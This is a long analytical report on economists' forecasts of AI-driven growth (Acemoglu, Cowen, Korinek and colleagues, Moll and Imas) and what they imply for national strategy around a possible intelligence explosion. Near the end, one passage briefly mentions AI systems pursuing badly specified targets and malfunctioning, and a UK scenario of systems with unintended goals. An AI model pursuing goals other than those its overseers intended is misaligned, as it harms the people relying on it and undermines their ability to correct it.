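# Economists' growth estimates and national strategy for an intelligence explosion

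## What would it mean for a state to plan around an intelligence explosion?

Forecasts of how much artificial intelligence will add to yearly economic growth differ by a factor of more than 300. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to add about half a percentage point to growth each year. In some models, capable enough AI makes world output grow by 30% a year or more. Tom Davidson examined these models in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023).

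The disagreement matters to governments because some strategists now urge them, and the United States above all, to plan for an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. In this report, a national strategy is explosion-based if its main choices assume that such an explosion may come soon. The growth estimates mostly concern a different event, so we generally can't count low estimates against these strategies or high estimates in their favor.

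### Levels, rates and explosions

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the world. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a country has the same workers and machines as last year and produces 1% more with them, its TFP has risen by 1%. The US Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) that growth in rich countries comes mainly from TFP because they already have plenty of capital. It also cautions that much of the productivity gain of the 1990s came from technological investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. TFP can therefore show the effects of a new technology years after the investment in it.

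A level effect is a one-time rise in output, and how much it raises yearly growth depends on how many years the rise takes. Suppose AI lifts GDP by 1.6%, the top of the range the council takes from Acemoglu. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.16 percentage points to growth each year, which would be hard to detect. If the whole rise came in one year, growth would jump from 2% to about 3.6% and then fall back.

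People easily confuse levels with rates. For example, 45% appears twice in the council's table of estimates. In a paper by Aldasoro and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements, AI raises US GDP by up to 45% after ten years, or a little under 4 percentage points a year. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, the economy grows by 45% *every year*, which multiplies it 41-fold in a decade. The council explains the difference in a note under the table, but its text combines the two into a single range.

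At a steady growth rate g, output doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years:

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after ten years | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | GDP per person in the leading economies since 1900 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | Roughly the recent growth of GWP |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 1.6 times | The world economy in the industrial era, on Hanson's figures |
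| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | The threshold for explosive growth |
| 45% | 1.9 years | 41 times | Hanson's case in which AI can do every human task |

Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product growing more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu also use a factor of ten. A decade of 30% growth would expand the economy as much as about 130 years at 2%.

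An intelligence explosion and an explosion in economic growth could each occur without the other. AI research is a tiny part of the economy, and nearly all of it happens on computers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that AI could take over this work before engineers solve robotics and while people still get haircuts as usual. He expects growth of 30% a year or more once superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) is applied to other fields, but allows that regulation and social resistance could hold down GDP. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like" conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). From a starting point of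 around $32 trillion, that is about 8% growth a year, far below Aschenbrenner's 30%.

Explosive growth requires AI that can do most human work cheaply. In the models, growth speeds up because the economy can use its output to build more AI workers, as it builds machines today, and those workers then produce the output needed to build still more. AI that stayed at about the human level would be enough, if capable robots came with it.

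### Three planning stances

Aschenbrenner's series is among the best-known arguments for treating an intelligence explosion as the central expectation. The argument depends on how many researchers AI could add. A leading laboratory has a few hundred people improving its algorithms, and algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year. Aschenbrenner projects that by about the end of 2027, AI could do these researchers' job, and the industry would have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million of them. That workforce might fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one, increasing effective computing power 100,000-fold or more.

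Researchers need computing power for experiments, and adding a million times more researchers does not create any. Aschenbrenner concedes this objection, and so predicts only a tenfold speed-up from a million-fold rise in effort. The last few tasks in a researcher's job may also take a year or two longer to automate. Even so, the essay predicts that superintelligence will arrive by the end of the decade and will probably give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage. The argument does not require progress to keep speeding up further progress forever. In the economists' terms, which Aschenbrenner borrows, a large enough level effect from the one-time arrival of all those researchers would produce a huge surge even if diminishing returns later ended it.

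In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought argues that states would have to make large decisions far faster than their institutions can handle, with little room for trial and error, so they need to prepare beforehand. Later chapters of *Situational Awareness* call for securing AI laboratories against spies and predict a government-led project to build superintelligence.

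Instead of racing, a state that expects an intelligence explosion could follow a three-part strategy modeled on nuclear strategy. Under deterrence, states discourage one another from rushing for AI dominance, for instance by threatening to disable a rival's project before it succeeds. Competitiveness means using AI to build economic and military strength in the meantime, which includes securing a supply of chips. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI systems, and the chips to run them, away from terrorists, much as states already guard fissile material.

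In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) favor more restraint. In their scenario, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which they offer as a recommendation, not a prediction. So strategists who agree that an explosion is close can still disagree about whether to speed up.

A second stance gives priority to diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across firms, agencies and households. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) that American security circles are wrong to picture a sprint of a few years to be the first country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that humans do. He expects a marathon, which the country that diffuses AI most effectively will win. A July 2025 commentary from the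 Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that the greatest long-term benefits go to countries that bridge the gap between invention and widespread adoption (CNAS 2025).

*Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Denny Center, turns this into a programme. Masoud takes the historical case of electricity from Ding. The dynamo did little for American productivity until decades later, after factories had reorganised and workers had retrained. Britain tried to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating during the Industrial Revolution, but they left anyway. Masoud therefore wants Washington to share computing capacity with allies and to pay for data centres and cloud systems in poorer countries through its International Development Finance Corporation, which had about $43 billion of exposure in 2025. Washington would keep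 export controls but also help partners who want to use American systems.

Masoud is also unusually explicit about pace. Policy arguments often assume either sudden breakthroughs or gradual improvement without saying so, and either assumption can waste scarce resources. "Overestimating speed can justify panic and overcentralization," Masoud writes, while underestimating it can leave institutions unprepared. Both warnings are fair, though the electricity analogy is less useful than it seems. It is good evidence that firms take a long time to absorb a new technology, but an AI laboratory that automates its own research does not have to wait for them.

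A third stance is to hedge. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) think leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are bullish or bearish about AI. They think AI could bring a shock within the decade like those that upset earlier presidents' plans. George W. Bush meant to reduce the country's global commitments until the attacks of September 11, and Joe Biden wanted a stable relationship with Russia until it invaded Ukraine. Officials could foresee many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they might take.

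In their RAND paper *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) suspect that AI's effect on national power may take longer to emerge than some enthusiasts claim. They compare six archetypal strategies and identify several "no-regret" steps that can serve as a foundation for a fuller strategy. These steps are attractive because a government can take them before it knows which forecast is right.

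*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, gives the most detailed version of hedging. It is by Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems in government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", brilliant at some things and poor at others, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. They say a government should take the world it thinks most likely as its base case and test each policy against it. It should also consider the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones, and ask which policies work in several of them, which it could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case proved false.

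A government cannot hedge everything. In one of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds, Washington guards the weights of its best models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). In another, it may do better to release safe versions openly. It cannot do both with the same model, and it cannot take the weights back once they are public, so someone still has to judge how likely the fast worlds are.

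### Decisions that turn on speed

Protecting AI laboratories is the clearest example of a policy that depends on how AI develops. Sullivan and Feldman would have the United States guard weights, training data and data centres against theft and sabotage if superintelligence is within reach and hard to copy, and China is racing to build it. They see little benefit in secrecy if progress is bounded and copying is easy. Security takes time to build, so a government that waits for proof of an explosion before starting may finish too late.

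The best policy on export controls also depends partly on how fast AI improves and partly on how easily advances can be copied. In the dangerous world just described, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability". Masoud argues that if progress is fast, doubling down on computing power gives a temporary advantage at best, and that control of chips becomes crucial when progress is slower. These positions are mostly compatible, because Masoud's fast world is also one in which copying is easy. When Sullivan and Feldman consider that combination, they too expect less from chip controls, and very little if China has developed its own alternative.

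Even a modest chance of an intelligence explosion can justify writing emergency plans. For an all-out race, Sullivan and Feldman contemplate a second Manhattan Project, which might need new legal powers or wider use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Officials would have to choose between a single secure project and several competing laboratories. Planning this on paper costs little, but starting such a project is very expensive and hard to undo, so it calls for much more confidence that the fast forecast is right. Starting one may also create the danger it is meant to address. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see serious security risks in an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy a lasting advantage. They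 favour making the country more resilient instead.

The case for spending on AI adoption is strongest if AI progress is slow, because the gains then come from using existing systems well. Such spending keeps some of its value if progress is fast. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes the competition as both a sprint and a marathon, in which a country accumulates the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a state that adopts AI quickly but carelessly can fall behind.

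### Growth forecasts in government documents

The American government published several growth forecasts in 2026 but did not base its AI strategy on them. The Council of Economic Advisers came closest to doing so. In a January paper, it reviews estimates from Acemoglu's up to Hanson's and acknowledges that AI able to perform all human tasks would lead to explosive growth, but it leaves the implications of AGI outside the scope of its analysis. The policies at the end of the paper, such as tax breaks for data centre equipment and faster permits, aim to improve America's standing on investment, performance and adoption. The council attaches growth figures only to the administration's deregulation across the whole economy, which it credits with an extra 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points of growth a year for two decades.

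The council also argues that recent investment seems to rule out the lowest few forecasts, because AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This inference is doubtful because that figure covers the investment itself, whereas Acemoglu was estimating what the economy gains when firms use AI. The council acknowledges in a footnote that the figure doesn't include any productivity gains from the investment.

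The White House expects AI to start "a new wave of profound economic transformation", according to the chapter *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in its *Economic Report of the President*, published in April. Another chapter, *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), forecasts growth of 3.0% a year over the 11-year budget window. That is fast for a rich country but far too slow for an economic explosion. In September the president signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented this as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". On its page for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government justifies the plan on the grounds that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. People could accept that argument whether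 they expect AI to change the economy quickly or slowly.

In Australia, there is a similar gap between the government's language about AI and its figures. In *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (The New Daily, 2026), Bill Browne looked at the Treasury's Intergenerational Report of September 2026 and earlier figures from the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body. He found that both project enough benefit from AI to roughly maintain the status quo, and that neither gives much reason to think life in 2046 will be completely different.

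## Does Acemoglu's low estimate rule out a sudden transformation?

Acemoglu's low estimate does not rule out a sudden transformation. He estimated how much an economy gains when AI makes some of its existing tasks cheaper, and he set aside the possibility that AI transforms research. His calculation is still worth following because it has only four inputs, and anyone who redoes it can see which ones keep the estimate low.

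Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points to growth each year, far less than other economists were predicting when he wrote. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two forecasts from 2023, one of 1.5 percentage points a year from economists at Goldman Sachs and one of 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

### Four inputs

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks. Workers do some of them and machines do others. AI can take a task over completely or help a person do it faster, and in both cases the task costs less. (The paper circulated as a draft from April 2024, which is why people usually date the estimate to that year.)

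Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, to calculate how much cheaper tasks enrich the economy. When one activity gets slightly cheaper, the theorem says, TFP rises by the percentage saving multiplied by that activity's share of GDP. If contract review makes up 1% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 20%, TFP rises by 0.2%. The method is convenient because a forecaster needs no other information about contract review.

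Acemoglu calculates the share of tasks that AI will affect from two studies. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) rated which job tasks a language model could speed up substantially, and Acemoglu uses their ratings to identify exposed tasks worth about 20% of GDP. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) found that 23% of the work that computer vision can do would be worth automating after accounting for the cost of the system. Acemoglu uses this figure as the share of exposed tasks that firms will find it profitable to give to AI within ten years. He therefore estimates that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks (0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046).

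Acemoglu estimates the saving on each task by averaging the results of two studies of early chatbots. Noy and Zhang gave professionals writing assignments, and those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer support agents with an AI assistant got through about 14% more work. The average is 27%. That saving applies only to labour, which makes up 53.5% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4% (0.27 × 0.535). Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade.

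GDP rises somewhat more than TFP, because cheaper production gives firms a reason to invest. Acemoglu puts the ten-year gain in GDP between 0.93% and 1.56%, depending on how much investment AI leads to. He also thinks his 0.66% estimate for TFP is probably too high, because the chatbot studies covered tasks that AI learns easily and that have a clear measure of success. In harder tasks, such as working out why a patient keeps coughing, the right decision depends on context, and nobody has an objective record of good outcomes for the AI to learn from. When he assumes smaller savings on these tasks, the gain in TFP falls to 0.53%.

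The 23% looks like the weakest of the four inputs, because it was estimated for a different kind of AI at the prices of the time. But raising it to 100%, so that firms used AI on every exposed task, would still increase TFP by only 2.9% over the decade (0.20 × 0.144), or under 0.3% a year. If firms used AI on every task in the economy, the gain would be 14.4%, or about 1.4% a year. Even if AI then cut the labour cost of all those tasks to zero, TFP would rise by 53.5%, or about 4.4% a year for ten years.

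The theorem is an approximation for small changes, and the last two cases go well beyond that range. When a task becomes much cheaper, people change how much of their money they spend on it, so the spending share used in the sum is no longer accurate. Still, the exercise shows that no choice of inputs brings the result close to explosive growth. Acemoglu's sum lacks the loop that explosive growth needs, in which output pays for more AI workers.

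### New goods and new science

Acemoglu's main estimate excludes gains from new tasks, meaning work and products that did not exist before AI. His reasons are that these gains are hard to measure, that the industry is more interested in automation and advertising, and that good new tasks may need new institutions and regulations before they appear. He does discuss harmful new tasks at some length, such as better ways to manipulate consumers.

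Tyler Cowen criticized this omission within weeks, in an April 2024 Marginal Revolution post titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Nobody can buy a product before it exists, so its price is in effect infinite. When it appears, its price falls by far more than a 27% saving, and the benefit can be large unless people already had something almost as good. Cowen's example is Character.ai, a popular service for chatting with AI characters. He adds that new technology, like international trade, raises productivity by driving the least productive firms out of business, which a sum over tasks does not capture. He also points out that Acemoglu never argues that the gains from new tasks would be small.

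Cowen is right that these omissions push the estimate down, and that a forecaster can't show AI's gains to be small by assuming that AI will do nothing new. But he doesn't redo the calculation, and his objections lead to only a moderately higher number. He would find a gain of about 0.7 percentage points *a year* plausible, and his own forecast is about half a point.

Acemoglu's other omission, AI that transforms science, matters more for national strategy. He leaves it out because he thinks it unlikely to happen within ten years. Cowen asks where that category begins, and whether better software engineering counts as new science. An intelligence explosion would start with this kind of engineering, applied to AI itself. Acemoglu may be right that AI won't transform science by the mid-2030s, but his estimate assumes this, so the low result isn't evidence for it.

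### What happens with other inputs

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the formula Acemoglu used and got a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times his. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows both sets of inputs side by side and lets readers try their own. Aghion and Bunel's inputs are 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times as large as Acemoglu's, and these differences multiply to about ten. Their result is equivalent to 0.68 percentage points a year, almost exactly what Cowen called plausible.

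*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to compare three possible paths to 2030, in which AI improves and spreads at different speeds. Anthropic's research institute published the paper in September.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
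| Share of that work done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving where AI is used | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The three scenarios give cost savings in logarithms, so the 0.80 in the extreme scenario means costs fall by 55% and productivity more than doubles wherever firms use AI. The modest scenario produces about the same total gain as Acemoglu's estimate, but in six years instead of ten.

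In the year to January 2030, GDP grows by 2.4% in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, against 2% without AI. Growth in the extreme scenario is so much higher than its average TFP gain of 2.1 points a year partly because that average covers six years, and most of the gain comes late. AI's abilities and its use both follow S-shaped curves, so very little happens in the first few years, but by the final year TFP alone is growing at 7.3%. Firms also invest so heavily that the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital can grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, reasoning that investors around the world finance data centres and builders finish them in a year or two.

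Growth of 15% would be more than three times as fast as in the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom, but only half the threshold for explosive growth. Much of it comes from AI spreading to new tasks, which can't continue once AI has reached all cognitive work, about 62% of employment by the paper's count. The scenarios don't include rapid progress in robotics.

The same paper lets readers check how much the approximation in Hulten's theorem matters. For the extreme scenario, multiplying the four inputs gives a TFP gain of 14.4%, while the exact solution is 13.4%. The approximation is therefore off by about one percentage point, whereas changing the inputs raises the estimate about twentyfold, from 0.66% to 13.4%.

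Even the extreme scenario doesn't model an intelligence explosion. Research receives a set share of GDP, so AI helps science mainly by making the economy richer, and by 2030 this adds just 0.6% to the stock of ideas. Korinek and colleagues say they omit important feedback between research and automation and that their figures for innovation are probably a lower bound. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development has to represent that by choosing faster-growing inputs. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

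In a large survey of economists and AI experts, disagreement about how capable AI will become accounted for just 5.2% of the variance in growth forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Most of the rest presumably comes from different views of how a given level of AI would affect the economy, including how quickly firms would adopt it. Asked to suppose extremely rapid progress in AI by 2030, the respondents still predicted growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

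### The evidence by late 2026

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City paper by Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), finds that U.S. output per worker has risen notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. A small set of industries accounts for most of the gain. Industries that use more AI have tended to grow faster, but AI adoption explains little of the overall gain.

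Researchers elsewhere in the Federal Reserve system have reached similar conclusions. At the San Francisco bank, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, see no strong evidence of a new era in two well-known measures of productivity, though the mixed signals remind them of the years just before the 1990s surge. Lichtenberg (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Fed study*, reports that researchers at the St. Louis bank went through nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls and also found no measurable effect of AI on the whole economy. One of those researchers suggested that AI may already be producing gains that the statistics cannot pick up.

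In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Federal Reserve Board staff Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) call the effect of generative AI on labour productivity uncertain. Some innovations raise growth only while they spread, and Acemoglu's calculation describes this kind of effect. The effect lasts longer when a widely used technology keeps improving and leads to further inventions, or when a technology makes invention itself more productive.

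All this is consistent with Acemoglu's estimate, but also with much faster change. Korinek and colleagues start all three of their scenarios from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14% of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. (Acemoglu expected 4.6% after ten years, so adoption is slightly ahead of a straight line towards that figure.) In Hulten's formula, 1.4% of work yields a TFP gain of between 0.25% and 0.4%, even with the savings assumed in the extreme scenario. That gain is too small to distinguish from the ordinary noise in productivity data. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so a government that waits to see it in the statistics will find out late which scenario it faces.

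Acemoglu's view has barely changed. In July 2026 he published an essay in *The Humanist Review of AI*, and Huxiu published a Chinese translation, *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5% of work over the next ten years, and notes that the gains have yet to show up in productivity statistics. In one of his examples, the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, but corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems meant that consumers got almost nothing from the technology for two decades.

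The example is good evidence for a low estimate of how much exposed work firms will give to AI. Acemoglu is less convincing when he writes that AI's achievements in programming and radiology are limited to laboratory conditions. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes the systems of 2026 as already working with high autonomy and surpassing experts in certain domains.

Acemoglu worries about AI even though he expects it to add little to growth. In October 2026 he posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and Joshua Gans, an economist who co-wrote *Prediction Machines*, answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints both sides. Acemoglu agrees that AI is "potentially very important and transformative". But he suspects that the laboratories are building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, meaning systems that pursue badly specified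 targets and become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. According to Gans, Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe domains and treat it more like a man-made pathogen than an everyday tool.

Gans replies that a system could be both superintelligent and distorted, which is the traditional worry in AI safety. He also argues that confining AI would stifle experiments. Gans seems right on the first point, since a badly chosen target does not prevent a system from being very capable. Either way, officials who cite Acemoglu's growth estimate as a reason not to worry about dangerous AI are drawing a conclusion he rejects.

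### Budgets and probabilities

A finance ministry can use Acemoglu's estimate as a cautious baseline for AI of the kind he modelled. For an economy of about $32 trillion, like America's, his range for the GDP gain comes to roughly $300 billion to $500 billion a year by the end of the decade. Aghion and Bunel's inputs would justify a baseline several times higher. Because the estimates differ so much, and productivity data cannot yet show which is closer, a government would be unwise to count on AI to close a deficit.

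Acemoglu's estimate gives no probability for a sudden transformation. It would be 0.66% whether officials put the chance of an intelligence explosion within ten years at 1% or 30%, because he calculated it for a world in which no explosion happens. Officials need other evidence for that probability, and they can plan for an explosion separately from the budget. The UK Government's planning for 2030 includes a scenario called "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, growth is substantial, many workers lose their jobs, and systems with unintended goals pose severe risks.

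## Would bottlenecks and slow diffusion give states time?

Acemoglu's estimate is low partly because he expects AI to do only a small share of the economy's work. Tyler Cowen expects AI to become extremely capable but still forecasts only about half a percentage point of extra growth a year, because slow institutions and people will limit how much the economy gains from it. If he is right, governments may have decades to adapt to AI's effects on jobs and budgets. They could have much less time to prepare for its effects on security, since an army or hackers can use a new capability long before most of the economy does.

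### Cowen's case for slow growth

Cowen's *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) starts with the cost disease, in which industries with stagnant productivity take up a growing share of the economy as productivity rises elsewhere. Cowen thinks a big part of American GDP already comes from inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises, and that these sectors won't adopt AI quickly or use it well. Their share of the economy would then grow as AI improves the other sectors.

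Human steps also matter more as AI improves. If AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times as fast but regulators approve drugs at the old rate, patients get about as many new drugs as before, though perhaps better ones. Energy shortages and employees who hate AI are obstacles too. Cowen told *The Economist* that the stronger AI is, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025).

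A more extreme version of this argument is the O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In some kinds of work, the worst performer limits what the whole group can achieve. Cowen's example is a basketball team with one poor defender, which lets the other team keep taking open shots. Where people and AI work together, the people will soon be the worst performers, and a smarter model will add little. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations that the machine can do without collaborating with humans. This exception could be important for strategy, because AI might eventually do AI research and hacking with few people involved.

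New technologies usually spread more slowly than even well-informed observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and Cowen expects AI to spread faster than that, but not immediately. He also notes that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, despite wars, a depression and many inventions. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

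None of this shows that growth will stay near 2% forever. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who heard about modern growth rates and raised bottlenecks as an objection. Cowen said he would tell the farmer it was going to take a long time, and the farmer would agree. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that bottlenecks delay faster growth, and governments need to know how long the delay would last.

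Cowen's last argument is that market prices show no sign of a rapid transformation, although traders know about AI. Long-term interest rates, for example, should rise if people expect to become much richer soon or to die, because either belief gives them less reason to save. Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI risk to invest accordingly. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that most of the investment advice he has heard from them is bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. That advice paid off, so the market had underestimated at least one part of the AI boom. Prices also average over many possible futures, so a 5% chance of an intelligence explosion might hardly move them.

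Cowen calls his estimate of an extra half a point of growth a year "very much a guess". Growing at 2.5% instead of 2% makes output about 16% larger after 30 years (1.025³⁰ ÷ 1.02³⁰ ≈ 1.16), a level that would take about 37 years to reach at 2%. He had not changed the figure by May 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026). He said then that 40% to 50% of GDP, including government, higher education and health care, would be very slow to adjust, and that 2.5% growth would be enough to bring the $39 trillion national debt under control.

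The slow sectors alone can't explain Cowen's low forecast. If 45% of the economy gained nothing from AI, the other 55% would need only about 0.9 points of extra growth to raise overall growth by half a point. So Cowen must also expect fairly small gains in the sectors that do adopt AI, and he bases that expectation on human bottlenecks and the O-ring model.

### How one slow good limits growth

A small example shows how much a bottleneck can limit growth. An economy has 100 workers and produces only software and nursing care, which people always consume in equal amounts. Each worker makes one unit a year of either good, so 50 are programmers and 50 are nurses. Then AI makes programmers ten times as productive. Because people still want equal amounts of software and care, most of the programmers become nurses, leaving about 9 programmers and 91 nurses. They produce about 91 units of each good,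 up 82% from 50.

| Change in productivity | Units of each good | Total rise in output | Growth per year if it takes 10 years | Growth per year if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software 10 times | 91 | 82% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Software 100 times | 99 | 98% | 7.1% | 2.3% |
| Software needs no labour | 100 | 100% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Software 10 times, care 2 times | 167 | 233% | 12.8% | 4.1% |

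After the first tenfold gain, a second adds only 9% to output. Even if software needed no workers at all, output could at most double from its starting level, because every worker would then already be a nurse. This is a small example of the cost disease, with care's share of workers rising from half to nearly all.

If the 82% rise took only a little over two years, though, growth would exceed 30% a year and then fall back. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, finds that rapid automation could cause a short surge in growth even if some tasks still need people. Bottlenecks limit the total gain and diffusion determines how many years it takes, so Cowen needs both arguments to conclude that annual growth will stay low.

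The example is too pessimistic because it ignores that people can usually replace some of an expensive good with a cheap one, but too optimistic because it assumes programmers can become nurses at no cost. The blog Conversable Economist describes an illustration by Jones with a smaller gain, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19%.

### A capabilities explosion with single-digit growth

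The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that it isn't a forecast. They argue that even this would be a huge change, because it would roughly double the economy in 15 years.

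They agree that explosive growth is possible in theory, and that a slightly modified undergraduate model produces it. But they think double-digit growth would require five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates. Spending doesn't shift to messy jobs, scarce physical inputs, or services that people want from other people.
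3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. Technology itself advances explosively because AI automates research.

The second assumption fails in the economy of programmers and nurses, where spending moves to care. Most forecasters give little attention to the third. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) objects that almost all economic studies of AI examine how much it could raise productivity, and few examine what people would want the extra productivity for.

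The fifth assumption may not be necessary. In one model in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, growth passes 30% a year even though technology doesn't improve, because AI workers are cheap enough to multiply quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that many people who argue from bottlenecks never calculate how much growth the bottlenecks would allow. That is a fair criticism of Cowen's half-point estimate. Moll and Imas at least say which assumptions would have to hold, so readers can check them as AI spreads.

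Moll has also bet against explosive growth. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. The sceptics lose if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough. At these odds, the bet favours the sceptics if the chance of such growth is below 20%. They would also win if growth reached 14%, so a win would be weak evidence that 4% to 5% was a good baseline. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total GDP grows by 15.4% in the best year, which is almost exactly the 15% threshold after subtracting population growth.

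The 3.5% forecast for a world of extremely rapid AI progress comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists surveyed put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid progress by 2030 but still expected growth of about 2.5% a year. Many pointed to slow, uneven diffusion and to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

### Military and cyber power can change before GDP

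These forecasts describe a whole economy, usually one country's, and a bottleneck that slows most countries might not slow all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that regulation could prevent explosive growth only with lasting global coordination, which may be infeasible because the incentives to use AI are strong and training it keeps getting cheaper. One large country might therefore start an explosion by removing its own bottlenecks, and its rivals would feel pressure to follow. This argument applies better to obstacles that governments create, such as slow permits, than to the limits of human colleagues, which governments can't remove by changing the law.

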